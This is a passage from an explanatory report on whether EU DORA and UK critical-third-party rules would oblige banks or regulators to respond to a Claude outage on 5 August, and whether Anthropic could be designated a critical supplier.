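Financial regulation comes closest to treating lost service as a problem in itself. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies. It counts any outside company that provides them with software, data or computing as a technology supplier, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*. Anthropic would be a technology supplier to any European bank that bought Claude directly.

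The bank itself has to report a major incident to its supervisor. Whether an incident is major depends on its effects on the bank's own business, such as how many clients it affected, how long it lasted and what it cost. A bank that had put Claude in its payment system might therefore have had to report the seven hours of errors, while one that used Claude only to draft emails might not. No bank is known to have reported the outage of 5 August.

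DORA also lets EU supervisors directly oversee "critical" suppliers. They designated 19 in November 2025, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* (2025). Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list, but Anthropic doesn't appear to be. The supervisors started with registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Anthropic could therefore be added if banks use Claude more widely.

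Supervisors may also scrutinize an AI company indirectly. Morgan Lewis' *EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) suggests that they could look at suppliers further down the supply chain by examining how the designated companies subcontract. This might matter for a bank that buys Claude through Amazon or Google.

The UK's rules have existed since January 2025, but they bind a supplier only once the Treasury designates it as a critical third party. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026, about three weeks before the outage, and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. More designations may follow, and the law sets no limit on the number.

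According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), designated companies have to manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, "particularly during major incidents". If that standard had applied to Anthropic, the gap of almost four hours between its updates on 5 August might have drawn questions, because it fell in the middle of London's working day. But oversight covers only services that matter to the financial system, so Anthropic would have had to be designated and important to British banks. As things stood, any financial firm that relied on Claude remained responsible for its own contingency plans.
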